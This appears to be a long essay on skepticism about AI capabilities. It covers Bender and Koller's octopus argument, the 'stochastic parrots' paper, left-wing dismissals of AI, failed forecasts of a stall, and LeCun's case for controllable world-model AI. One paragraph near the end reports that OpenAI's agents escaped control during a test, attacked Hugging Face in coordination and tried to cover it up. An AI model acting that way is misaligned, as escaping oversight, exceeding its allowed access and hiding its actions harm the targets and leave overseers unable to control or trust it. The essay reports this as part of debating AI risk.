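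Those results concern weak evidence for an ability, which better tests can fix. A harder problem is that even when the ability is real, whether it amounts to understanding depends on how "understanding" is defined. If understanding a proof means being able to find its gaps, adapt it to a new case and answer questions about it, then a model that reliably does all this understands the proof. If it means having an experience of seeing why the proof works, no amount of correct mathematics can settle whether the model understands it. People who disagree about whether a chatbot understands may therefore agree on everything it can do. Bender and Koller supply a definition.

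### The octopus argument

Their argument belongs to an older line of thought. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. The room appears to understand Chinese, although nobody in it does. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the point as the need for symbols to connect eventually to something outside language, such as perception or interaction with the physical or social world.

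Bender and Koller apply this to learning from text. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic expressions and something outside language, namely the intents that people use those expressions to communicate. In their notation it is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), each matching an expression to an intent.
2. To understand an expression is to work out *i* when given *e*.
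3. A language model's training data contain only form, the *e* half of the pairs.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the other half.
5. A system with only this training therefore cannot learn meaning, however large it is.

The octopus thought experiment is meant to make step 4 persuasive. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

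The octopus handles small talk well, since people exchange such messages mostly to keep each other company. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it has seen B respond to similar messages with praise, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Here, Bender and Koller write, A would realize she wasn't talking to B, if she survived. GPT-2 responded "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

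The story makes two claims: that the octopus doesn't know what the words mean, and that sooner or later it will fail in practice. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) accepts a version of the first and drops the second. It holds that even if A never noticed the switch, the octopus's messages would have no meaning of their own, because the octopus cannot connect them to anything. This version of the argument makes no prediction about what chatbots can do, so no chatbot's success could refute it. The practical claim is riskier because a chatbot's success can count against it. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, perhaps because people have written a good deal about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that their octopus had heard only two islanders chatting, and that the catapult was supposed to be new.

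Bender and Koller's central argument is about what any system could learn from form alone, but people often read it as a finding that particular models perform poorly, which better engineering might fix. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) objects to researchers who cite it that way. The misreading is partly understandable, because Bender and Koller also wrote that a system trained on form alone would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and their bear scene is a prediction of failure.

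The simplest objection is to steps 1 and 2. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that if understanding means recovering a speaker's intent, and the octopus never has access to intents, the conclusion is true almost by definition. That doesn't make it false, and the definition is sensible for linguists studying conversation. But someone who defines understanding by what a system can do can reach a different answer without contradicting Bender and Koller.

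A more interesting challenge to step 4 is that some philosophers think words could get their content from structure that matches the world. The relations among words could mirror relations among things, with "coconut" standing to "palm" and "milk" somewhat as coconuts stand to palms and milk. Similarly, the shape of the streets on a map might be enough to identify the city even if all the labels were in an unknown script. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus story is most persuasive to readers who already assume that only causal or informational contact with the world can give words their content.

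Experiments provide evidence that the structure is there. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses work on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or pictures. Researchers can map the embeddings from language models onto those from vision models accurately enough to find the right visual concept from its textual representation alone. So text carries a surprising amount of information about how things look. This is a problem for step 4, but it may not refute it, because the researchers had visual embeddings to match against and the octopus does not. The octopus might still be unable to pick out a coconut on its first day ashore, but the results suggest that it would learn to quickly.

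Step 3 fits current systems least well. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings of text. But training on people's ratings gives a model some information about what a questioner wanted, and many current systems also learn from images. In a second thought experiment in the 2020 paper, Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but has no compiler and never sees what any program does with an input. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they argue that this model could not learn it. If so, a developer who lets a model run its code and learn from the results is giving it the information that the imagined model lacked. Their argument doesn't apply to such a system, and they did not claim that it would.

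"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is fairly mild in its skepticism about language models and does not forecast that AI will stall. Its abstract calls the success of large language models on many tasks "exciting". The paper says such models might well become important components of a system that understands language as people do, though they are not close to being such a system by themselves.

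### The parrot passage and the paper around it

The phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared the following year, in the paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed it Shmargaret Shmitchell). They argued that text from a language model cannot rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. In their account, despite appearances, the model haphazardly stitches together bits of language from its training data, using the probabilities with which they combine and without reference to meaning.

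The randomness and the dependence on training data were facts about the models of the time. But whether a model works without reference to meaning depends on how meaning is defined, as in the octopus example. Researchers can investigate whether a model has some internal model of the world, and the work on matching text to images is relevant to that question.

Even friendly readers find parts of the passage hard to accept. Salvaggio (2026) goes through it sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜*. On the claim about listeners, Salvaggio notes that the training data are full of people sharing thoughts with one another, although the model gets their written words but not the intention behind them. Salvaggio has the most trouble with the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, because an industry now uses human feedback to adjust the text to an imagined reader.

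The sentence that calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" takes up a few lines of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a fourteen-page paper whose main question was whether language models could be too big. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists the paper's topics as environmental and financial costs, undocumented data full of dominant viewpoints and worse, and synthetic text that can mislead people or reinforce oppression. Its recommendations included weighing the costs before building a model and documenting the data carefully. The paper also said that larger models had extended the state of the art on a wide array of tasks, and that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form".

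If that last remark is read as a limit on what language models will ever do, it is hard to test unless someone says in advance which tasks require more than manipulating form. A skeptic in 2021 might have said that writing a working computer program was one of them. Now that models write working programs, the same skeptic can say that manipulating form was enough.

In the education interview, Bender said the authors had felt they were "on thin ice" with the passage because they doubted that many people would want text that a model had made up by itself. In late 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, people mostly used language models as parts of other systems. In automatic transcription, for example, the model helped choose among the possible wordings of a recording, so the content came from the person speaking.

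The phrase "stochastic parrot" then came into general use. The American Dialect Society chose it as AI-related word of the year for 2023, and OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that he was a stochastic parrot, "and so r u". Bender finds it insulting to apply the phrase to people. She told her interviewers that the metaphor is better based on the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than on the bird, which presumably has an inner life.

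By Bender's account, the more direct inspiration for the phrase "stochastic parrots" was an email about "randomized parrots" from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a leading voice on the danger of AI. The email doesn't show what Russell thinks of today's systems, but its role in the phrase's origin counts against treating talk of parrots as a sign that someone isn't worried about AI.

### What its authors say now

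In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper with Bender, published *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, in which she says the phrase refers to language models, not AI. In May, Bender published *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, in which she says the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis or a level of capability. She also says that building AI is neither worthwhile nor feasible.

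Mitchell's distinction is helpful because a chatbot may now combine a language model with a search engine, a calculator and a program that runs code. A description of the language model doesn't necessarily apply to the whole system, and it would apply even less to a future system that used some other method.

Bender's position is harder to classify, partly because she rejects the term "AI". In her encyclopedia article, she argues that John McCarthy coined it as a marketing term for a 1956 summer project, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her view, programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate or imitate conversation are separate systems, and giving them one name makes it look as if a single technology is learning to do everything. She also thinks the idea that machines can simulate learning and intelligence has only ever been a conjecture.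 *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing such systems by what people build and use them to do.

This explains a reaction that could easily be mistaken for denying that AI capabilities are advancing. According to *On Flocks*, a post on Salvaggio's blog, Bender responded to an earlier essay there that began "AI technology is advancing" by saying she had not got past the first sentence. She then asked which systems the author meant and how the author was measuring "advancing". Someone who thinks "AI" names no single thing can object to that sentence without denying that particular programs have improved.

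But Bender also doubts some of the improvement. In a footnote in the encyclopedia article, she puts the word "capabilities" in quotation marks and says that claims about them are extrapolations from particular tests. She writes that those claims remain unsupported without a theory of how a system beats chance. This asks too much, because doctors could tell that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how, and a model's success on fresh problems is evidence of an ability even if nobody can explain it. Bender accepts something like this for machine translation. She told her interviewers that people can test it on the languages and documents they care about, but not a machine that supposedly does everything. A programmer can test a chatbot on programming in the same way.

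### Correct by chance

On November 12, 2024, Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She added that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She had said much the same in the interview a few weeks earlier. Taken literally, her remark about chance is a claim about capability, which is hard to reconcile with her later statement that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is not a claim about capability.

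Suppose a chatbot takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. Random guessing would average 25 right answers and very rarely get more than 40, so a chatbot that scores 90 is not guessing at random. If saying that a language model is right "by chance" means that it does no better than a random process, the claim is wrong, and was wrong in 2024.

Bender's slides for the same lecture suggest that she meant something else. In them, she warns that a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, presumably because people stop checking it. She adds that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, since people would lose the chance to compare sources and refine their questions. She would not need that argument if she thought accuracy was impossible. On this reading, "by chance" means that a model produces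 plausible text, which is sometimes true, but nothing in the process aims at truth. That claim is compatible with almost any score, so it fits with calling the phrase a description.

Even the milder claim, that a language model's right answers come by chance, is too strong for current systems. It fits the pure text predictor of 2020 better than its successors. People write "Lima" after "the capital of Peru is" because Lima is the capital, so a model that has learned from their writing gets the answer right for a reason. When developers reward a model for correct solutions, they also select for correctness. The model's right answers are therefore not accidents, though it may have no concern for truth.

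The two statements can therefore be reconciled if "chance" is read charitably, but a listener could fairly take the Magic 8 Ball comparison to mean that chatbots barely work. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* also reports Bender as saying that these systems do not reason or create, which most people would take as a claim about what they can do. Writers who treat the parrot phrase itself as a denial of capabilities misread it. They have better grounds if they quote Bender's other remarks, but neither Mitchell's point about what the phrase names nor the octopus argument depends on those remarks.

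Bender's belief that building AI is not feasible matters more for the question of extinction, because it contradicts claim 3 in the chain, that AI will reach human level by some method. Neither the parrot passage nor the octopus argument establishes this belief, since both concern systems that learn from text alone. A person could accept both and still expect a machine with cameras, hands and a different kind of training to match human beings within 20 years.

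## Skeptics who do deny that AI is advancing

Some critics say that AI has stopped improving or is about to. More say that it is only autocomplete and leave readers to draw that conclusion. In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans quoted many of them in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI newsletter Transformer. His subject is the political left, and hardly any of the passages he quotes concern human extinction, so he is not describing risk skeptics as such. But his examples fit the "fake" half of Newton's division much better than Gary Marcus does.

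### What Kagan-Kans found

One of his main examples is Cory Doctorow, the science fiction writer and technology critic, who called AI "just a word guessing program" in a December 2025 speech. He also cites four magazines. *The Nation* compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about adding 2 and 3, and inferred that AI can't be relied on to learn and develop as a person would. *The New Republic* wrote that chatbots predict the next word and cannot think or understand language. According to *The New York Review of Books*, chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier text. The literary magazine *n+1* wrote that language models have great power to process patterns but no judgment, "let alone intelligence". A social media post saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" got more than 70,000 likes.

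Kagan-Kans thinks such passages rely mostly on the words "just", "simply" and "only" to make their argument. He traces the idea to Emily Bender, whom he reads more carefully than many of her opponents do. He says her claim that training on form cannot "in principle" produce meaning is philosophical, so no improvement in the models could change it. People who repeat the claim at third hand believe it is about measured ability.

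He also has an explanation for why they hear so little to the contrary. Researchers who expect fast progress have tended to move to companies, partly because the computing power is there, and those who stay in universities are more doubtful on average. Someone who trusts professors and distrusts companies will therefore hear mostly from doubters. (He adds that the same sorting has probably made the companies too optimistic.)

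Kagan-Kans's weakest point is his objection to Doctorow's claim that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with it anyway. Kagan-Kans finds it "practically Cubist" that managers would try to fill a position with something that doesn't work. But managers do buy things that don't work, as police departments did with ShotSpotter.

Kagan-Kans grants several exceptions. Senator Bernie Sanders was already warning that Congress paid too little attention to AI. In April 2026, Common Dreams reported, he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss the danger of uncontrolled advanced AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, said his constituents came to him worried about what AI could do, not dismissing it. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, rejects the autocomplete view but sympathizes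 with the distrust behind it, since the technology industry had spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency. Kagan-Kans concludes that left-of-center politicians are doing better on AI than left-wing intellectuals.

Garrison Lovely had already made this complaint from within the left, writing in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that the left mostly "isn't seriously engaging with AI". He repeated the passage in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* (2024).

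### Three of the quotations in context

Doctorow's speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, published on Pluralistic, is mostly about money. He argues that dominant technology companies have run out of markets to conquer, but their share prices depend on investors expecting growth, so they need one bubble after another. Kagan-Kans puts the word-guessing remark "at its heart", but Doctorow makes it while explaining why AI's programming mistakes are hard to spot. For example, if two standard code libraries follow one naming pattern and a third, for historical reasons, does not, a model will tend to invent the regular name for the third. Hackers know this, so they publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for programs to load it.

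He also says that AI can find some tumors that radiologists miss and that experienced programmers get real use from it. He predicts a financial bust, after which most of the large models will disappear because nobody can afford to run them, while small models for transcribing, summarizing and editing pictures will survive. He can predict this without denying that AI has improved, but it does imply that the most capable systems will soon go away, which is a forecast about capability even though his reasons are commercial.

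The *New York Review* sentence comes from an essay by the science writer James Gleick, *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* (2025). He says that language models do not think or understand and cannot form mental models of the world, but he accepts that AI has progressed. Just before the sentence about regurgitation, he lists things that people once thought machines would never do, including translation, recognizing faces and beating everyone at chess, and suggests adding formulaic essays to the list. Part of what alarms him is how well chatbots now impersonate people.

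Kagan-Kans quotes *n+1* more than once, most importantly from its autumn 2025 editorial, which is available as Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*. The editors acknowledge a "boom in sophistication" and say that chatbots arrived faster than anyone had expected. Then they predict that the bubble will burst and that the pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". This forecast is a form of capability denial. They offer little support for it beyond GPT-5 and a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had also spoken of a bubble. Their main purpose is to persuade writers and editors to refuse machine-made text, and their argument for that doesn't depend on the forecast.

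Of these three, one denies that AI understands, one predicts a bust, and one denies further progress. Kagan-Kans quoted all of them accurately but mistakenly treated them as a single opinion, although he had noticed, in Bender's case, that a claim about meaning differs from a claim about ability.

### The replies from the left

Brian Merchant, one of the commentators Riley called neo-Luddites, replied within days in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (Merchant 2026). Polls show that Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Local coalitions have blocked data centers, several states have found majorities for regulating AI, and the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant credits much of this to left-wing criticism, though he allows that AI executives have themselves done a lot to frighten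 people. He suspects that those who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject.

This is a good answer to the charge that the left has abandoned the debate. It doesn't address whether left-wing magazines describe the technology correctly, because campaigners can stop a data center even if they are wrong about what AI can do.

Catherine Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Her group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights and consumer organizations in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that anyone working on AI policy on the left "has to admit this sentiment is widespread", referring to the belief that chatbots fool people with statistical guesses about sentences. Her account is in some ways better evidence than his quotations, because she knows these people as allies and has no obvious reason to make them look foolish.

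Bracy says that whether these skeptics are wrong "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already changing society regardless of how near AGI is. That seems right for her purposes, since a rule against software that suppresses wages is worth having even if the software never improves. But whether they are wrong matters a great deal to the question of catastrophe, because an AI that nobody can control would have to be far more capable than a wage-setting program.

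### How close the parallel with climate denial is

Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete argument to an old argument that carbon dioxide, at only 0.04% of the atmosphere, is too scarce to warm the planet. Carbon dioxide has a warming effect even at that concentration because its molecules absorb infrared radiation, while those of nitrogen and oxygen do not. He says people who make either argument mistake a description of a mechanism for proof that its effects must be small. The comparison is accurate as a criticism of that one inference.

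The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman took the comparison with climate denial much further in his 2026 video essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. Climate deniers said first that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad. AI's critics, in his telling, said that it was a parrot, then that it would never reason, then that no serious business used it, then that the economics didn't add up. To show that AI kept improving in the meantime, he cites METR, a research group that measures the length of programming tasks AI can finish by how long they take a skilled person. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by early 2026.

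Bregman is right that some critics use retired arguments and then find new ones, but he names hardly anyone who held all these positions in turn. If one person calls chatbots parrots and another doubts their profits, neither has changed their argument. He also says that the "central conviction" of Noam Chomsky, Bender and Timnit Gebru was that the whole project would soon hit a wall. This has some basis in Chomsky's case, since Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that such programs were "stuck in a prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution". But it misrepresents Bender and Gebru, whose 2021 paper acknowledged that larger models kept doing better on tests.

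The comparison with climate change denial has other limits. Oil and coal companies gained from doubt about climate change, but AI companies gain when people believe AI is powerful, so readers have better reason to distrust the AI industry's claims. Bregman partly answers this concern by replying that independent academics have also been moving their forecasts to earlier dates. Merchant's allies also want a great deal of regulation, which people who denied climate change mostly opposed.

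The more serious difference is that the evidence establishes that AI is improving, but not that it will escape human control. METR's numbers, like measurements of rising carbon dioxide, show an increase, and anyone who denies it is ignoring data. The claim about control is closer to a projection of what that increase will do, and experts are divided on it. It is therefore reasonable to use the word "denial" for the belief that AI isn't improving, but not for the belief that people will be able to control it.

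Even the magazines are less uniform than the comparison suggests. In April 2026 *The Nation* published Tarnoff (2026), *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, in which the technology writer Ben Tarnoff says that the debate about language models is not simply between truth-tellers and OpenAI's marketing department. He thinks the models are strange and only partly obedient, and he wants to restrict where companies can use them. He also says he does not worry about AI killing everyone. Tarnoff is a left-wing critic writing in a magazine that Kagan-Kans cited as an example of dismissal, but his lack of worry about extinction does not come from thinking the machines are fake.

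### Earlier claims that it could not be done

AI researchers have sometimes answered warnings about AI by saying that the feared outcome could not happen. Stuart Russell collected examples in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The one that surprised him most came from the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel wrote in 2016 that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not possible. As far as Russell knew, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said that their field's long-standing goal was out of reach, and they said it during a period of fast progress. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. He suspected that they were partly defending their field against what felt like an attack.

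Other researchers said only that the goal was very distant. Russell answered Andrew Ng's line about overpopulation on Mars by saying that humanity was already working on the move to Mars and had given no thought to what people would breathe there. He also liked to tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an eminent expert who rules something out can soon be proved wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and the history of AI has at least as many examples of experts predicting advances too soon. Gleick recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

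The claim that human-level AI is impossible still has distinguished defenders. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who has advised the European Commission and the United Nations, makes it in *The AI Paradox*, the book Tarnoff was reviewing. She compares expecting human intelligence from AI to expecting airplanes to lay eggs because they keep flying better. She denies claim 3 in the chain, that AI will reach human level, but cheerfully accepts that AI will keep improving. Her analogy works if "intelligence" includes feeling and imagining as a living creature does. It works less well for the abilities that matter to catastrophe, such as planning and persuasion, because AI could surpass humans at those without feeling or imagining as they do.

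### The stall that did not come

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 after years of promotion, and many people found it disappointing. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik, in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* (2025), called it "a bust". He wrote that perceptions of AI's march toward superhuman intelligence, and toward becoming a threat to humanity, had come to "a screeching halt". Cal Newport was more cautious and posed the matter as a question in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* The *n+1* editors made their prediction in the same few months.

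Marcus had expected trouble for longer, having published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, he reminded readers that he had doubted the technical foundations since GPT-2 and the economics since August 2023. He wrote that it was hard to say whether the moment had come.

Within weeks of the *n+1* editorial, as Kagan-Kans points out, three companies released models that were plainly better. The forecast fared even worse over the following year. One of the best tests of it is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals whom clients had paid. Nobody designed these projects with language models in mind. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of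 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high.

Unsolved problems in mathematics provide a different sort of evidence, because a model can't look up their solutions. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) mentions in passing that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. In 2022, Alexander and Marcus were arguing about whether a language model could count trophies on a table.

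Many people besides the skeptics also guessed too low. Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in an October 2026 post, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the two were at $100 billion in July.

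A writer who predicted a stall in 2025 was badly wrong, but nearly everyone else underestimated progress too. Marcus has a partial defense that the *n+1* editors lack. He had told Newton that any improvement in generative AI would probably come from something besides more data and computing power, and some of it has come from other methods, such as training on problems with checkable answers and giving models tools. His narrow claim about diminishing returns could therefore be true. It was still a poor guide to what would happen, and a reader who believed in 2022 that AI was "hitting a wall" would have been unprepared for almost everything that followed.

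The prediction of a financial crash is a separate claim. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow was still urging people to pop the bubble, and Kagan-Kans agrees that a crash is entirely possible. Fast-growing revenue doesn't rule one out if spending grows even faster. Doctorow and Bregman both point out that crashes can leave useful infrastructure behind. Doctorow gets his home internet through fiber-optic cable that survived the WorldCom fraud, and Bregman notes that trains still run on track from the railway manias. They disagree about how much AI would survive a crash.

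### Where the critics are still right

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, is the best recent support for the view that AI is unreliable. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average dropped to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with those than with text.

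Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that when a person does one thing well, you can usually guess that they will be good at similar things, but with AI you often can't. The same family of systems can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations and misread a simple picture.

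Doctorow's argument about human oversight helps his case more than his remarks about word guessing do. He argues that people who supervise an AI stop noticing its errors when those errors become rare, just as airport screeners reliably spot water bottles but miss the guns that government testers smuggle through. A radiologist who reviews 100 AI readings a day would see about three mistakes daily at 97% accuracy and stay alert. At 99.9%, she would see one every two weeks and may well approve it. Patients could still be better off, because there are far fewer mistakes in total, but the human check that is supposed to catch the remaining ones weakens as the AI improves. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI capabilities staying the same.

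The Remote Labor Index also partly supports the critics. An agent that matches a professional on 41% of projects still falls short on most of them, and a company that fired its freelancers because of the 41% figure would regret it. "AI can't do your job" was a fair summary for most freelancers in 2025, but it was becoming a risky one by the end of 2026.

### When refuting the capability claim is a fair reply

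Doctorow's speech briefly addresses AI safety, which he calls "nonsense". He says that adding words and computer chips to a word-guessing program will not make it sentient, any more than breeding faster horses will lead one of the mares to give birth to a locomotive. He also argues that talk of doomsday helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful, but this has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. His confidence that there is nothing to worry about therefore rests on the horse analogy.

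A writer worried about AI risk who replies to Doctorow by showing what word-guessing programs have done since is answering the argument he made. The reply is incomplete, because he speaks of sentience and the usual case for danger doesn't require it. A system could plan, deceive and seize resources without feeling anything. But he uses the program's supposed limits to dismiss the whole subject, so evidence about those limits is relevant. Such evidence is also relevant to Hiltzik's argument, which connected the disappointing launch of GPT-5 to the fading of AI as a threat. By that reasoning, the much better models that came afterward are a reason to worry more.

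In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), David Futrelle's account in *The Nation*, reports that independent researchers later found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. Futrelle writes that a "surprisingly large subset" of progressive critics dismissed the reports as marketing. That dismissal relies on a belief about what the agents could do, which the researchers' findings directly address.

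It is fair to group these skeptics together because they share a premise and the reply is aimed at that premise. Refuting it removes one reason for thinking that AI isn't dangerous, but doesn't prove that it is, and a skeptic may have other reasons, as Steven Pinker does. Alexander accuses him of doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and cites his 2023 remark that he doubted it would "improve exponentially". That quotation proves less than Alexander suggests, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect AI to improve. Pinker also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any mind has to learn about the world by slow observation and experiment. His latest piece, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), discusses consciousness, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. A better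 score on a mathematics test doesn't refute those points, and Alexander, to his credit, goes through Pinker's arguments one at a time.

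## Yann LeCun's case that human-level AI will come and can be controlled

Yann LeCun expects machines to match people at everything and isn't worried by the prospect. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for research on the neural networks behind today's AI with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now warn of catastrophe. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, when he left to start AMI Labs, a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026).

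His case has six premises:

1. Language models are useful but will not lead to human-level AI.
2. Systems that learn a model of the physical world can get there.
3. Human-level AI will come, possibly within a decade or so.
4. Engineers can make such systems pursue the objectives people set, under guardrails that apply while the system is running.
5. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.
6. Progress will be gradual, so engineers will have time to make the systems safe, as they did with jet aircraft.

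### What he expects, and when

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains. He is less definite about when. In July 2025 he told Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* that it might happen within the next decade. Five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path" to human-level AI. He said it could take ten years or more, and that more was likely because the work is "almost always harder than we think". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), which includes a transcript, summarizes his forecast less cautiously as five to ten years. Capacity reports that in May 2026 he was still saying human-level AI would not come soon.

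LeCun expects human-level AI later than the heads of some AI companies do, but early enough for the argument about catastrophe to apply. His forecast is at least as bold as Carlsmith's for 2070.

LeCun rejects making language models bigger as a route to human-level AI. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he said in 2026 that they were useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but "simply not a path to human-level intelligence", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Gary Marcus has similar doubts, but LeCun's come largely from years of trying to teach machines by showing them video. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video, and a system that tries to predict every detail learns little about how the world works. LeCun told Thompson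 that a four-year-old has taken in as much information through sight as the largest language models get from all the public text on the internet.

*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun used robots to make the same point in October 2026. He said AI has mastered language, but no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

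LeCun told an audience in April that "AI sucks," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that, at another event, he called language models "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data. A journalist who saw only those two quotations could easily put him in Newton's "fake and sucks" camp, even though he was raising a billion dollars to build human-level AI by another method.

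### World models

LeCun uses "world model" to mean a program that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. His method for learning one is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns video into a compressed description, and another predicts how that description will change. The description can leave out details such as the texture of a carpet, so the system doesn't need to predict them. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts the pressure in a tank without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty is that the encoder can end up giving every video the same description, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

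There is some evidence that the method works. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the system could direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, using a picture of the desired result as its goal, without any training data from those laboratories. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is much simpler than housework, and a picture of the desired result is about as simple as an objective can be.

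### How the design makes a decision

LeCun calls his overall design objective-driven AI, and he published a version of it in 2022 as *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It makes decisions in a cycle:

1. **Perception.** Cameras and other sensors supply data, from which the system estimates the present state of the world.
2. **Proposal.** A part called the actor suggests a sequence of actions.
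3. **Prediction.** The world model works out what state each action would lead to.
4. **Scoring.** A cost module checks how far the predicted states fall short of the objective and whether any of them breaks a guardrail.
5. **Search.** The actor tries other sequences and keeps the one with the lowest cost.
6. **Action.** The system carries out the start of the plan, looks again and repeats the cycle.

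*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares the cycle to model-predictive control, an established engineering method. In slides from the same year, LeCun (2023) also includes a short-term memory of past states and their costs, and a configurator that sets up the other parts for each task.

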